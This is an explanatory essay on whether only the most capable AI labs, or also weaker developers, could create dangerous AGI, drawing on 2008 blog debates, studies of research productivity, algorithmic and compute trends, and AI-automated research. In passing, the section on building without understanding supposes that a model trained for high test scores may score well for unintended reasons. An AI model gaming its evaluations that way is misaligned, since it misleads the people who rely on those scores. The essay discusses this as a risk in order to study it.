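# Who could create dangerous AGI: only the most capable lab, or also a weakly competent developer?

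## What is the disagreement, and where did it begin?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build it, and many researchers think a badly made AGI could do damage on a very large scale. They disagree about which developers could cause that damage. Some think only the few leading organizations matter, because nobody else can build AGI or affect when it arrives. Others reply that a much less capable developer could still produce a system nobody can control, and that many developers press ahead with little idea of what they are making.

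Most of the disagreement already appears in two blog posts from September 2008, when AGI research was a small field with an eccentric reputation.

### Terms

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." Hanna and Bender (2025) cite this definition in *The Myth of AGI*, which attacks the whole concept. They consider AGI a vague label whose definitions vary to suit the economic interests of the people trying to build it.

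The term "AGI" is vague, and no generally accepted test for it exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a test. The term is vague partly because people use it for two properties. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, separates how general a system is from how able it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

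The exact threshold for AGI matters to the question of who could build a dangerous one mainly because it affects timing. If Huang and Brockman are right, a leading company has already settled the date, and the debate is now about artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.

Rigour means how thoroughly a developer understands, tests and secures a system before going further. It differs from skill, since a team can be very good at making a model more capable and still do little to find out how it behaves or to stop outsiders from stealing it.

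Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend, while misuse means that people deliberately use an AI to do harm. A misaligned AI can be dangerous even when the people using it mean well, so the danger depends heavily on whether its developer can notice and correct the fault. Misuse requires someone with bad intentions and access to a capable system, and that person may not have built any AI.

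A leading lab is a developer whose models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. A follower is a developer whose models are less capable than those of the leading labs.

### The two views as arguments

Few people have set out either position in full, so a reader has to assemble both from partial statements. The leader-only view is that the most capable developers alone determine when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. Its premises run roughly like this:

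1. AGI needs advances that only the most capable researchers, with the best equipment, can make.
2. The date of its arrival therefore depends on those researchers. A weaker project neither brings the date forward nor gets there first.
3. The first AGI settles most of what follows, because its developer (or the system itself) can act before anyone else has anything comparable.
4. So the danger depends on how the leading labs behave, and a weak project mostly wastes its investors' money.

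The weak-developer view is that a developer well below the best could still create a dangerous AI:

1. Nothing prevents an unqualified person from starting an AGI project.
2. A developer can make a system work by trial and error, and by borrowing what others have found, without understanding why it works.
3. Making the system safe takes more understanding than making it work.
4. So some developers have enough skill to build a dangerous AI and too little to build a safe one.

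The two sides disagree mainly about how much understanding AGI requires. If building it takes deep theory, developers who lack the theory will fail harmlessly, but if trial and error is enough, they may succeed without knowing what they have made. The sides disagree much less about whether safety is harder than capability, since someone who thinks only the leading lab could create dangerous AGI can accept that it is and argue that weak developers never get far enough to need safety. The dispute also depends on whether the first AGI settles what follows. If it doesn't, a developer who builds AGI a year later can still cause a catastrophe.

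### Four questions in one

People who argue about this tend to slide between four questions:

- Who sets the date? This concerns timing only.
- Who builds the first dangerous system? It need not be whoever sets the date. A leading lab might make the decisive discovery and handle it carefully, while a follower copies the discovery and skips the care.
- Who can do harm afterwards? Once a capability exists, developers who contributed nothing to it may reproduce it, and people who develop nothing may misuse it.
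- Whose conduct can outsiders change? A government may have a firm hold on three large companies at home and none on an anonymous team abroad, whichever of them is more dangerous.

Both the leader-only view and the weak-developer view are easy to overextend. The leader-only view is most plausible when applied to timing. Even if only the best researchers affect when AGI arrives, others might still be able to cause a disaster with it. Similarly, showing that a careless follower could do harm doesn't establish that it would do so before a leading lab does, or that nobody could stop it.

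### "Above-Average AI Scientists"

Both views appear, not yet separated, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Above-Average AI Scientists*, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 28 September 2008. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit, on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose aims would reliably be good for people.

At one of the first AGI conferences, Yudkowsky had met a man who ran a funded research project at a major corporation, with AGI as its declared goal. The man had better academic credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience, lots of computing power and probably at least three times the salary. Yudkowsky complained that the man, like nearly everyone in the field, was rushing to write code when he should have waited for a theory precise enough to let an AI improve itself and remain stable. Journalists sometimes asked Yudkowsky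 whether the world needed laws to stop such people.

Then, over lunch, Yudkowsky made a remark about evolutionary psychology and learned that the man was a creationist who rejected evolution because it contradicted the Bible.

Yudkowsky concluded that this man would not succeed, because he thought nobody who held that belief could know enough about thinking to build an AGI. But he also learned at the lunch that there was "no test you needed to pass" before starting an AGI project. Until then he had half assumed that anyone who took on a task with such large consequences would be capable of it.

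The creationist was an extreme case. Most people at AGI conferences struck Yudkowsky as ordinary above-average scientists, better than those at a random mainstream AI conference but well short of the great names. He attributed this to a selection effect. In the early days, first-rate researchers such as John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, would attempt general intelligence because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, someone as capable as Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, knew what he could and could not do, and made his career in mainstream AI. That left AGI to people who mostly had not grasped the difficulty, though Yudkowsky allowed for exceptions such as the researcher Steve Omohundro.

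He thought these people were dangerous as a "mob" rather than individually, because they could "learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate hacks as a community." The mob might eventually produce a working AI by accident, much as natural selection produced human intelligence, and with about as much control over the result.

Both camps can therefore cite the same few pages. For the leader-only view, Yudkowsky dismisses a well-funded project because its head lacks ability, and says this is why he does not panic when yet another project promises general intelligence within five years. For the weak-developer view, he describes a field with no entrance test, in which unexceptional people edge towards AGI by pooling whatever works. These passages are consistent because he is reassured about individual projects but alarmed about all of them together.

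Neither camp's position follows from the post alone, though. That one creationist could not build AGI does not show that only the very best researchers could, since the necessary level of skill might lie anywhere in between. And a community can be dangerous without making a weak developer dangerous, because somebody still has to assemble the final system from the pooled results, and the post leaves open how skilled that person must be.

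In the comments, one reader accused Yudkowsky of presuming to know, after a few minutes' chat, that a person could not contribute to progress. Yudkowsky answered that he had never said they could not contribute, only that "they couldn't have cracked it." This is a significant concession about timing. If ordinary researchers supply some of the partial successes, they help AGI arrive sooner, even though none of them could build it alone.

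### The best project may still be unsafe

Two days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky applied the criticism to himself. In late 2002 he had looked back at his 1997 AGI proposals and concluded that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have ended in disaster. He had once had careful arguments for going ahead at full speed, but he now thought their quality made no difference to the outcome. He wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve," meaning that even the best available project could kill everyone, because the problem does not get easier to suit the people working on it.

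Much of the post is about why AGI researchers resisted delay. Yudkowsky observed that they could easily picture a rival succeeding first but found it hard to picture their own mistake killing six billion people. They usually answered calls for delay by saying that projects that cared nothing for safety would then win. Concern for status also discouraged delay, since a researcher who admitted to being unready to write code lost standing at once.

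The point tells against a comfortable version of the leader-only view, in which the world is safe provided that the most careful competitor stays in front. That competitor also has to be careful enough in absolute terms. A leading lab's own chief scientist has since expressed a related worry. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment is the work of preventing misalignment.)

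In 2008, Yudkowsky did see one reason for hope. Answering readers of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he proposed that there is a limit to "how smart you can be, and still be that stupid." Anyone able enough to build AGI would probably come to see the danger and slow down. He admitted that he was generalizing from one data point, his own change of mind. A reader replied that intelligent people can simply have different values, citing oil executives, who are effective but seem readier than most to impose high risks on third parties. The reader added that even a moral person may work inside an institution that pushes them to act otherwise. The reply is strong because Yudkowsky's hope depends on capable people also being cautious.

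### What readers objected to

Several readers of *Above-Average AI Scientists* thought Yudkowsky was wrong about how progress happens. James Miller argued that most of the benefits of innovation had come from gradual improvements to existing products. For that kind of work, he wrote, fifty people barely able to earn a master's degree in chemistry would be worth far more than one person as intelligent as Yudkowsky. He suspected that AGI would come from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search, and noted that Google did not need a precise theory of stable self-improvement to keep improving its search engine.

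Carl Shulman answered that saying four geniuses with 200 passable assistants will do better than six geniuses is quite different from saying 2,000 passable programmers will do better than the four geniuses and their assistants. Miller replied that passable programmers contribute in either case. Both had a point. In Shulman's first comparison, ordinary people can speed up the work even though a few exceptional people remain indispensable, which makes it hard to settle the timing question by asking only who the best researchers are.

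*Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* later raised a related complaint, questioning Yudkowsky's apparent belief that an organization as small as his own could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had said that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when a government tries to develop AI, though he allowed that this might change. Events have since favored the critics on this point. The systems that Huang and Brockman now describe as AGI came from a company with vast resources, and Miller's guess that a commercial product might reach AGI without a precise theory also looks right.

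Other readers doubted that Yudkowsky could judge ability by eye. The fullest objection came from "Ben G", evidently the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Yudkowsky answered by full name two days later. Goertzel did not believe that intelligence could be ranked on a single scale. He argued that a person might be mediocre at the kind of thinking Yudkowsky prized and outstanding at another, and that nobody yet knew which kind AGI would need. He saw no reason why a creationist could not solve the scientific and engineering problems involved. Another reader pointed out that Thomas Bayes and Robert Aumann were religious and still made major contributions to the theory of rationality.

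Hanson suggested to Yudkowsky that he might be judging intelligence by the same rules of thumb that had got successful people promoted, in which case his impressions would not confirm that they were intelligent. Yudkowsky accepted that this was a serious objection. He still defended his judgement of large differences in ability, as opposed to ranking twenty similar job candidates, and asked what better standard he should use. The question is fair, but it leaves his calm poorly supported. If nobody can reliably tell a hopeless project from a promising one by briefly meeting the person who runs it, then nobody can safely ignore a project on that basis.

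A reader called Phil took a different line. Yudkowsky, he wrote, feared a group of AI scientists because they were not smart enough to make a safe AI; Phil feared Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky thought that he was. Somebody protested that Yudkowsky would build nothing until he had a formal proof of safety. Phil thought it likelier that he would convince himself he had one. He suggested scoring the people who might build AGI by

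intelligence × precision ÷ self-estimate of precision,

where precision is the share of a person's answers that are good. Take two equally intelligent people who are right half the time. One knows it, and scores 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 times their intelligence. The other expects to be right nine times in ten, and scores 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56 times. A reader named Nick noticed a flaw: someone who is right nine times in ten and knows it also scores 1, so the formula gives no credit for being precise and aware of it. Nick proposed dividing intelligence by one plus the gap between precision and self-estimate. Phil admitted the flaw but preferred to keep a formula that punishes overconfidence more than modesty.

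The arithmetic was only an illustration. Phil added to the dispute by identifying a kind of dangerous developer that neither view describes well, someone near the top in ability who has thought hard about safety and trusts their conclusions too much.

Another reader asked why many mediocre researchers would be more dangerous than a single laboratory, and supposed that society would be safer if more people took part in the invention. Someone else doubted that an AGI built from half-baked theories could easily improve itself, any more than a person could by operating on their own brain.

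### From the fringe to the largest companies

The field that Yudkowsky described no longer exists. According to Musser, a few researchers championed AGI in the 1990s during an "AI winter," one of the slumps that have regularly followed booms in the field. Goertzel recalls that if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase." Since then, the idea of AGI has guided trillions of dollars of investment.

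The change is clearest in what companies will pay to hire people. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) describes signing bonuses of $100 million and one offer that reportedly passed $1 billion. Meta invested $14.3 billion in the company Scale and hired its chief executive for a team devoted to superintelligence. Talented people who know how good they are no longer avoid AGI. Even Norvig, Yudkowsky's example of a top mind who stayed away, co-wrote an essay in 2023 saying that AGI was already here.

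Yudkowsky had allowed for something like this, warning in 2008 that a breakthrough might repopulate the field with "Norvig-class minds" and that nobody should then assume the newcomers would understand safety as poorly as earlier researchers did. His sketch of the typical AGI researcher is therefore weak evidence about today's leading labs. It may still fit some of the developers behind them, who can now learn from far more than one another's partial successes.

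### Who holds these views now

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to stating the timing half of the leader-only view in August 2025, though he was describing a bet that companies were making. A television interviewer had asked him how small the group of sought-after researchers was, and what they knew that others did not. Altman answered that the hope was that there would be a handful of algorithmic ideas left to find, and a "medium-sized handful of people who can figure them out." His own estimate, Ma reports, was that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people in the world could do this work, far more than the bet assumes.

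The premise that the first AGI determines what follows has a firmer source. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, wrote in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that the first powerful AGI was "likely to be the one that matters." The exchange was about whether to solve safety before building anything.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal dated 30 November 2026, comes closest to a leader-only position on whose conduct should change. In it, Altman and Brockman called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits make most sense if the danger lies with the developers closest to reaching them, though this is an inference from the proposal and not something Altman and Brockman wrote. The complete leader-only argument remains a composite of positions that these people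 hold in part.

A better-known slogan for the weak-developer view is the title of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book's central claim, quoted by the University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped, is that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Under this claim, the danger does not depend on who builds the system, but whether a weak group could build it remains open.

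The book's companion website discusses that gap under the heading *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a thought close to the one that kept Yudkowsky calm in 2008. It also criticizes the leading labs. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, puts the chance of a catastrophe for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, and the website objects that even at those odds people should be scrambling for some alternative to both "never proceed" and "charge ahead."

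## Do a few top researchers decide when advanced AI arrives?

Companies bidding for star researchers believe that only a few people can find the ideas still missing for AGI. If they are right, those people largely determine when AGI arrives, and a forecaster can ignore everyone else. The leader-only view's claim about timing depends on this belief being true.

### What the claim requires

A researcher's effect on when AGI arrives is how much later it would have arrived if that person had never worked on it. If someone finds a necessary idea in 2027 that others would have found in 2029, they bring AGI forward by at most two years. If a chip shortage would have delayed AGI until 2028 anyway, they bring it forward by only one year.

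Even if some researchers produce far more than others, the best ones decide when AGI arrives only if they find ideas that it needs and that their rivals would take years to reach. AGI must also not be delayed by anything slower, such as building data centers. If all that holds and the rest of the field mostly copies, weaker developers could follow quite close behind without affecting the date.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) describes publications, funding and citations as extremely skewed, with only a tiny minority of scientists advancing their fields through published work. But credit exaggerates the differences between people. Whoever publishes first gets the citations, even if a rival was a month away, and rivals have sometimes been very close. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Darwin hurried to publish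 on natural selection after Alfred Russel Wallace sent him much the same theory. When several groups are converging on a discovery, losing the best of them delays it only slightly.

Computing power could also determine how soon AGI arrives. An idea that works only on computers nobody has built yet won't bring AGI closer until someone builds them.

### What happens when a star scientist dies

Early deaths come close to an experiment nobody can run, which is to remove the best people from a field and see whether it slows down. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the coauthors of 112 academic stars who died prematurely and unexpectedly. On average, the coauthors' quality-adjusted publication rate fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed lower.

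That is a real loss, but only among people who had worked with the star, whereas the 2019 study covered whole fields. Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite life scientists, roughly 5 percent of the relevant workforce, and identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The team used an algorithm that groups papers by content to identify the 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. The team then matched those subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose stars had survived, and compared how the number of papers changed in each group after the death.

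After the star scientists died, papers by their collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, so total output rose by around 5 percent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The newcomers mostly came from other fields, drew on different literature and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers. They seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge famous scientists in their own field, not because the stars controlled grants or journals.

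If AI research works the same way, no individual can shift the date much, and a dominant figure may even hold some lines of work back, but there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields like high-energy physics, where equipment costs so much that a few large teams do everything, and work on the most capable AI models increasingly looks like that. An outsider with a new idea in cell biology can apply for a grant, while one with a new idea about training the largest models needs the use of somebody's data center. The study also concerns the loss of one person at a time, which is very different from the closure of an entire leading lab.

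### Ideas and computing power

Language models offer more direct evidence, because researchers can retrain old designs and compare them with new ones. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which discoveries were responsible.

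They used a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs computation C to reach some level of performance, and a new method needs only C ÷ f(C), then the gain is f(C). A gain of 10 means that the new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation. The gain depends on C because some improvements help more in large training runs than in small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and swapped their components one at a time. Most changes made little difference. All the tested improvements together gave a gain of 7.9, well below the 21.7 that they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. Two changes, however, became more valuable with scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word after another, to Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was a new rule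 for dividing a computing budget between the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Extrapolating to a large training run of 2023, about 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP), they arrived at these figures:

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| New rule for dividing the budget | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller changes combined | 2.6× | 12% |
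| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Because gains multiply, the shares compare logarithms: ln 352 ÷ ln 3,360 is about 0.72.

This result gives some support to the view that a handful of ideas are decisive, since one invention accounts for nearly three quarters of the progress in the reconstruction. But its inventors, a small group mostly at Google, published it in 2017, and any developer could use it from then on. The second change corrected a mistake by some of the best researchers in the field. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his coauthors recommended spending extra computation mainly on bigger models. Two years later a team at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate.

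The Transformer's value also depended heavily on scale. In the experiments, its advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 to 29 as the target became harder, and the figure of 352 is an extrapolation of that trend. For a small run of 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period may have amounted to only a factor of about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of better hardware. An idea like this can look unremarkable on a small machine, so the labs with the most computing power are the most likely to notice its value. This advantage comes from the leading labs' wealth rather than from employing the cleverest people.

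The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. Its results are sensitive to the exact slope of the LSTM's improvement, and it stops at 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, study a later period. They took a public recipe for building models and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. At their largest budget, 10^19 FLOP, better text produced a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. Their 2019 recipe already used a Transformer, so this fits with the earlier study in that published refinements added comparatively little after one very large change of design.

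Filtering web pages doesn't seem to require skills that only a few dozen people in the world have. But Patel and Han point out that much of the work on models made larger training runs possible, a benefit their efficiency figure leaves out, and that large models may need less carefully chosen text than small ones. Both studies also rely on published methods, so they would miss any valuable idea that a leading lab had kept secret.

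Meanwhile, the leading labs' spending on computation has grown sharply. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI. The quality of Anthropic's staff can't have improved nearly as much.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with much less computing power can compete through talent, or through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Having less compute makes experiments harder to run, which limits how far talent can make up for the shortage. For example, a brilliant researcher who can test one idea a month may well learn less than a good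 one who can test ten.

Followers do still catch up. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that many Chinese companies had roughly matched the best open models in only six months, and that some had started only after DeepSeek's success. But catching up doesn't by itself affect when AGI arrives. To change that date, a follower has to find something the leaders lack or push them to go faster.

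### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta has tested the value of star researchers most directly. From 2025 it hired well-known researchers at extraordinarily high pay for a new superintelligence team. The first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, Muse Spark, was out by April 2026 (newsletter *Weekly AI Intelligence Synthesis*, 2026). It did not put Meta in the lead. In November 2026 the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

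This counts against the idea that a company can take the lead by hiring top researchers. It is weaker evidence that these researchers don't matter, because nobody knows how Meta would have done without them, and a team assembled from several companies may need more than a year to work well together.

*High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes American labs recruiting one another's staff for the "secret sauce" behind a competitor's success, so that knowledge spreads slowly and expensively. On this reading, part of a $100 million bonus pays for knowing what worked at the recruit's last employer. That helps the company that is behind, but it does much less to change when AGI arrives, because another company already had the knowledge.

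DeepSeek looks like the opposite case. A 2025 Hoover Institution study found that DeepSeek's researchers had mostly trained in China, so the company had not relied on people from famous Western universities and labs. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 rivaled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. OpenAI had previewed o1 only four months earlier, without publishing its method.

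DeepSeek, however, is a poor example of a weak developer. Training in China is no sign of low ability, and the company had unusual resources. Lynskey's *LLM History Series* reports that its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had acquired a large stock of advanced chips, reportedly tens of thousands, before American export controls took effect. OpenAI had also already shown that the approach worked, which spares a follower much of the exploration. DeepSeek's success is evidence against the view that the necessary people all work at a few Californian companies. It doesn't show that ordinary researchers would have done the same, or that DeepSeek would have done it first.

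Comparing two companies provides only weak evidence, especially when they differ in computing power, management and freedom from commercial pressure as well as in staff. But anyone who used pay or reputation to predict which company would do better in its first year of trying would have been wrong.

### When AI does more of the research

All of this evidence concerns research done by people. AI now writes much of the leading labs' code, which could change how much any individual researcher matters.

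METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon on mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

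Real research is messier than METR's test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI use in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, he found the extrapolations 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Estimates of how much faster AI makes researchers are rough too. METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of around fourfold from an Anthropic document and around twofold from a METR study, both given with strong caveats in the original sources. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make an individual researcher at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

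Producing eight times as much code need not mean doing eight times as much research. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If coding becomes eight times faster, the same project takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 = 0.56 of the time, so research speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Researchers would then spend all their time on judgement, and the quality of that judgement would distinguish one from another.

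Models are also still weakest at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but a computer can't check the choice of a research direction in the same way.

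Forecasters at the AI Futures Project call this kind of judgement "research taste" and model it separately from coding. For now, AI may well make the people who have it more important, because each of them can direct far more work. That may not last long, since Kwa's simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures model predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032.

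The top companies may keep their lead even if individual researchers matter little. Automated research needs computing power and good models, and the leading labs have the most of both. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Other developers can pay to use the models that OpenAI releases, but not the ones it keeps for itself. Improving training data, which contributed so much in Patel and Han's experiments, also seems well suited to automation. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test different data and see what works. A lab with enough chips could run huge numbers of these tests with little need for exceptional researchers.

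More automated researchers won't produce proportionally more progress, though. Phil Trammell, in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argues that even millions of them could run into limits on how well a lab can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Such limits would reduce the leaders' advantage but not necessarily remove it.

OpenAI's data seem to show that progress in pretraining has already sped up. Pretraining is the first stage of making a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Loss is the logarithm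 of perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between. If it is the natural logarithm, perplexity was falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent a year.

The faster rate is based on less than a year of models, and people, rather than AI, may be responsible for most of the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. The sudden improvement might then be a backlog of human research applied all together to larger training runs, which seems at least as good an explanation as automation. Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not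 depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code.

Reinforcement learning may explain another apparent acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each lab's progress on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reasoning models a year later, though many people attribute its speed-up to AI assistance. If so, an important method took about a year to have its full effect at a second leading lab, which then used it to overtake the first. Epoch AI's earlier *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributed recent acceleration to reasoning models.

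METR had better access when it examined Anthropic directly, and by Newsroom America's account it found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to interpret it. Anthropic said it had redacted confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers." So at least one leading lab believes it knows things that its rivals would take time to discover but could use quickly if they had them.

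Whichever explanation is right, the acceleration happened at the leading labs. The leader-only view of timing therefore looks broadly correct about organizations but rather doubtful about individuals. A few companies probably have more influence over the date than all the others combined, but much of that influence comes from money and equipment. The case for a few irreplaceable people is strongest for research judgement, which nobody has measured well.

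### One lab's date is everyone's date

Even if one lab alone decided when AGI arrived, other developers could still be a source of danger. Google's researchers probably did more than anyone else to hasten today's language models by inventing the Transformer. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, and developers in China and elsewhere now build on it too. The inventors had no control over how careful any of these developers would be.

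Weaker competitors can also affect when advanced AI arrives, even without contributing any ideas, by making the leaders afraid to wait. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described some American companies as scrambling to fight back. A lab under that pressure may still make every important discovery itself, but its competitors have influenced how fast it works and how long it spends on testing.

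When a leading lab moves faster, its followers usually arrive sooner too. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag held and a leading lab reached AGI in 2028 instead of 2030, its followers would have it by 2028 or early 2029 instead of 2030 or early 2031, leaving two years less to learn how to control it.

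## Could a developer of modest skill build a dangerous AI?

On the weak-developer view, a team that is mediocre by the standards of the whole field could still end up with a dangerous AI. This is bolder than the same claim about a company four months behind the best lab, because such a company is still competent. The mediocre team might stumble on a method that works, use computing power in place of insight, take what others have made, or have AI do the work it can't do itself.

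### Building without understanding

The oldest argument that a developer of modest skill could build a dangerous AI starts from natural selection. Genes varied at random, and variants that left more descendants became more common. This process produced human intelligence, so it is possible to make something intelligent without knowing how intelligence works. A research community can do much the same by trying thousands of changes, publishing those that help and building on one another's results. Unlike evolution, researchers can also guess which changes are worth trying. This is the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's worry about a "mob" that accumulates hacks.

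The comparison with evolution also suggests why the result might be dangerous. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception to avoid having children. Similarly, a developer who selects for high test scores may get a system that scores well for reasons nobody intended. A developer who doesn't understand the system has little chance of noticing this.

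Natural selection proves that blind search can work, but not that anyone has enough computing power to do it. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that animals' nervous systems performed very roughly 10^41 FLOP over evolutionary history. One of the largest training runs in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 200 trillion times less.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that our own existence is poor evidence that blind search finds intelligence easily. Any species that wonders how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion.

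Even so, AI development now looks more like this picture than it did in 2008. A language model's abilities come from training, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors, rather than from code written by hand. Developers find out afterwards what the model can do. Even the best developers have succeeded despite being wrong about basic matters. For example, the mistaken 2020 rule for dividing a computing budget made models less efficient than they could have been, but the models still worked.

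This is good evidence that a developer doesn't need a deep theory of intelligence. It is weaker evidence that modest skill is enough, because the people who trained those models were outstanding engineers, even if they lacked such a theory.

### Computing power in place of insight

A developer with enough computing power may get by with worse ideas, as Nick Bostrom argues in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, more hardware probably lets people build machine intelligence with less understanding and more brute force. It also gives small projects a better chance against larger ones, and Bostrom expects small projects to care less about safety. The notes describe hardware and software as substitutes. For example, a program could play the board game Go equally well with a good algorithm on a modest machine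 or a poor algorithm on an enormous machine.

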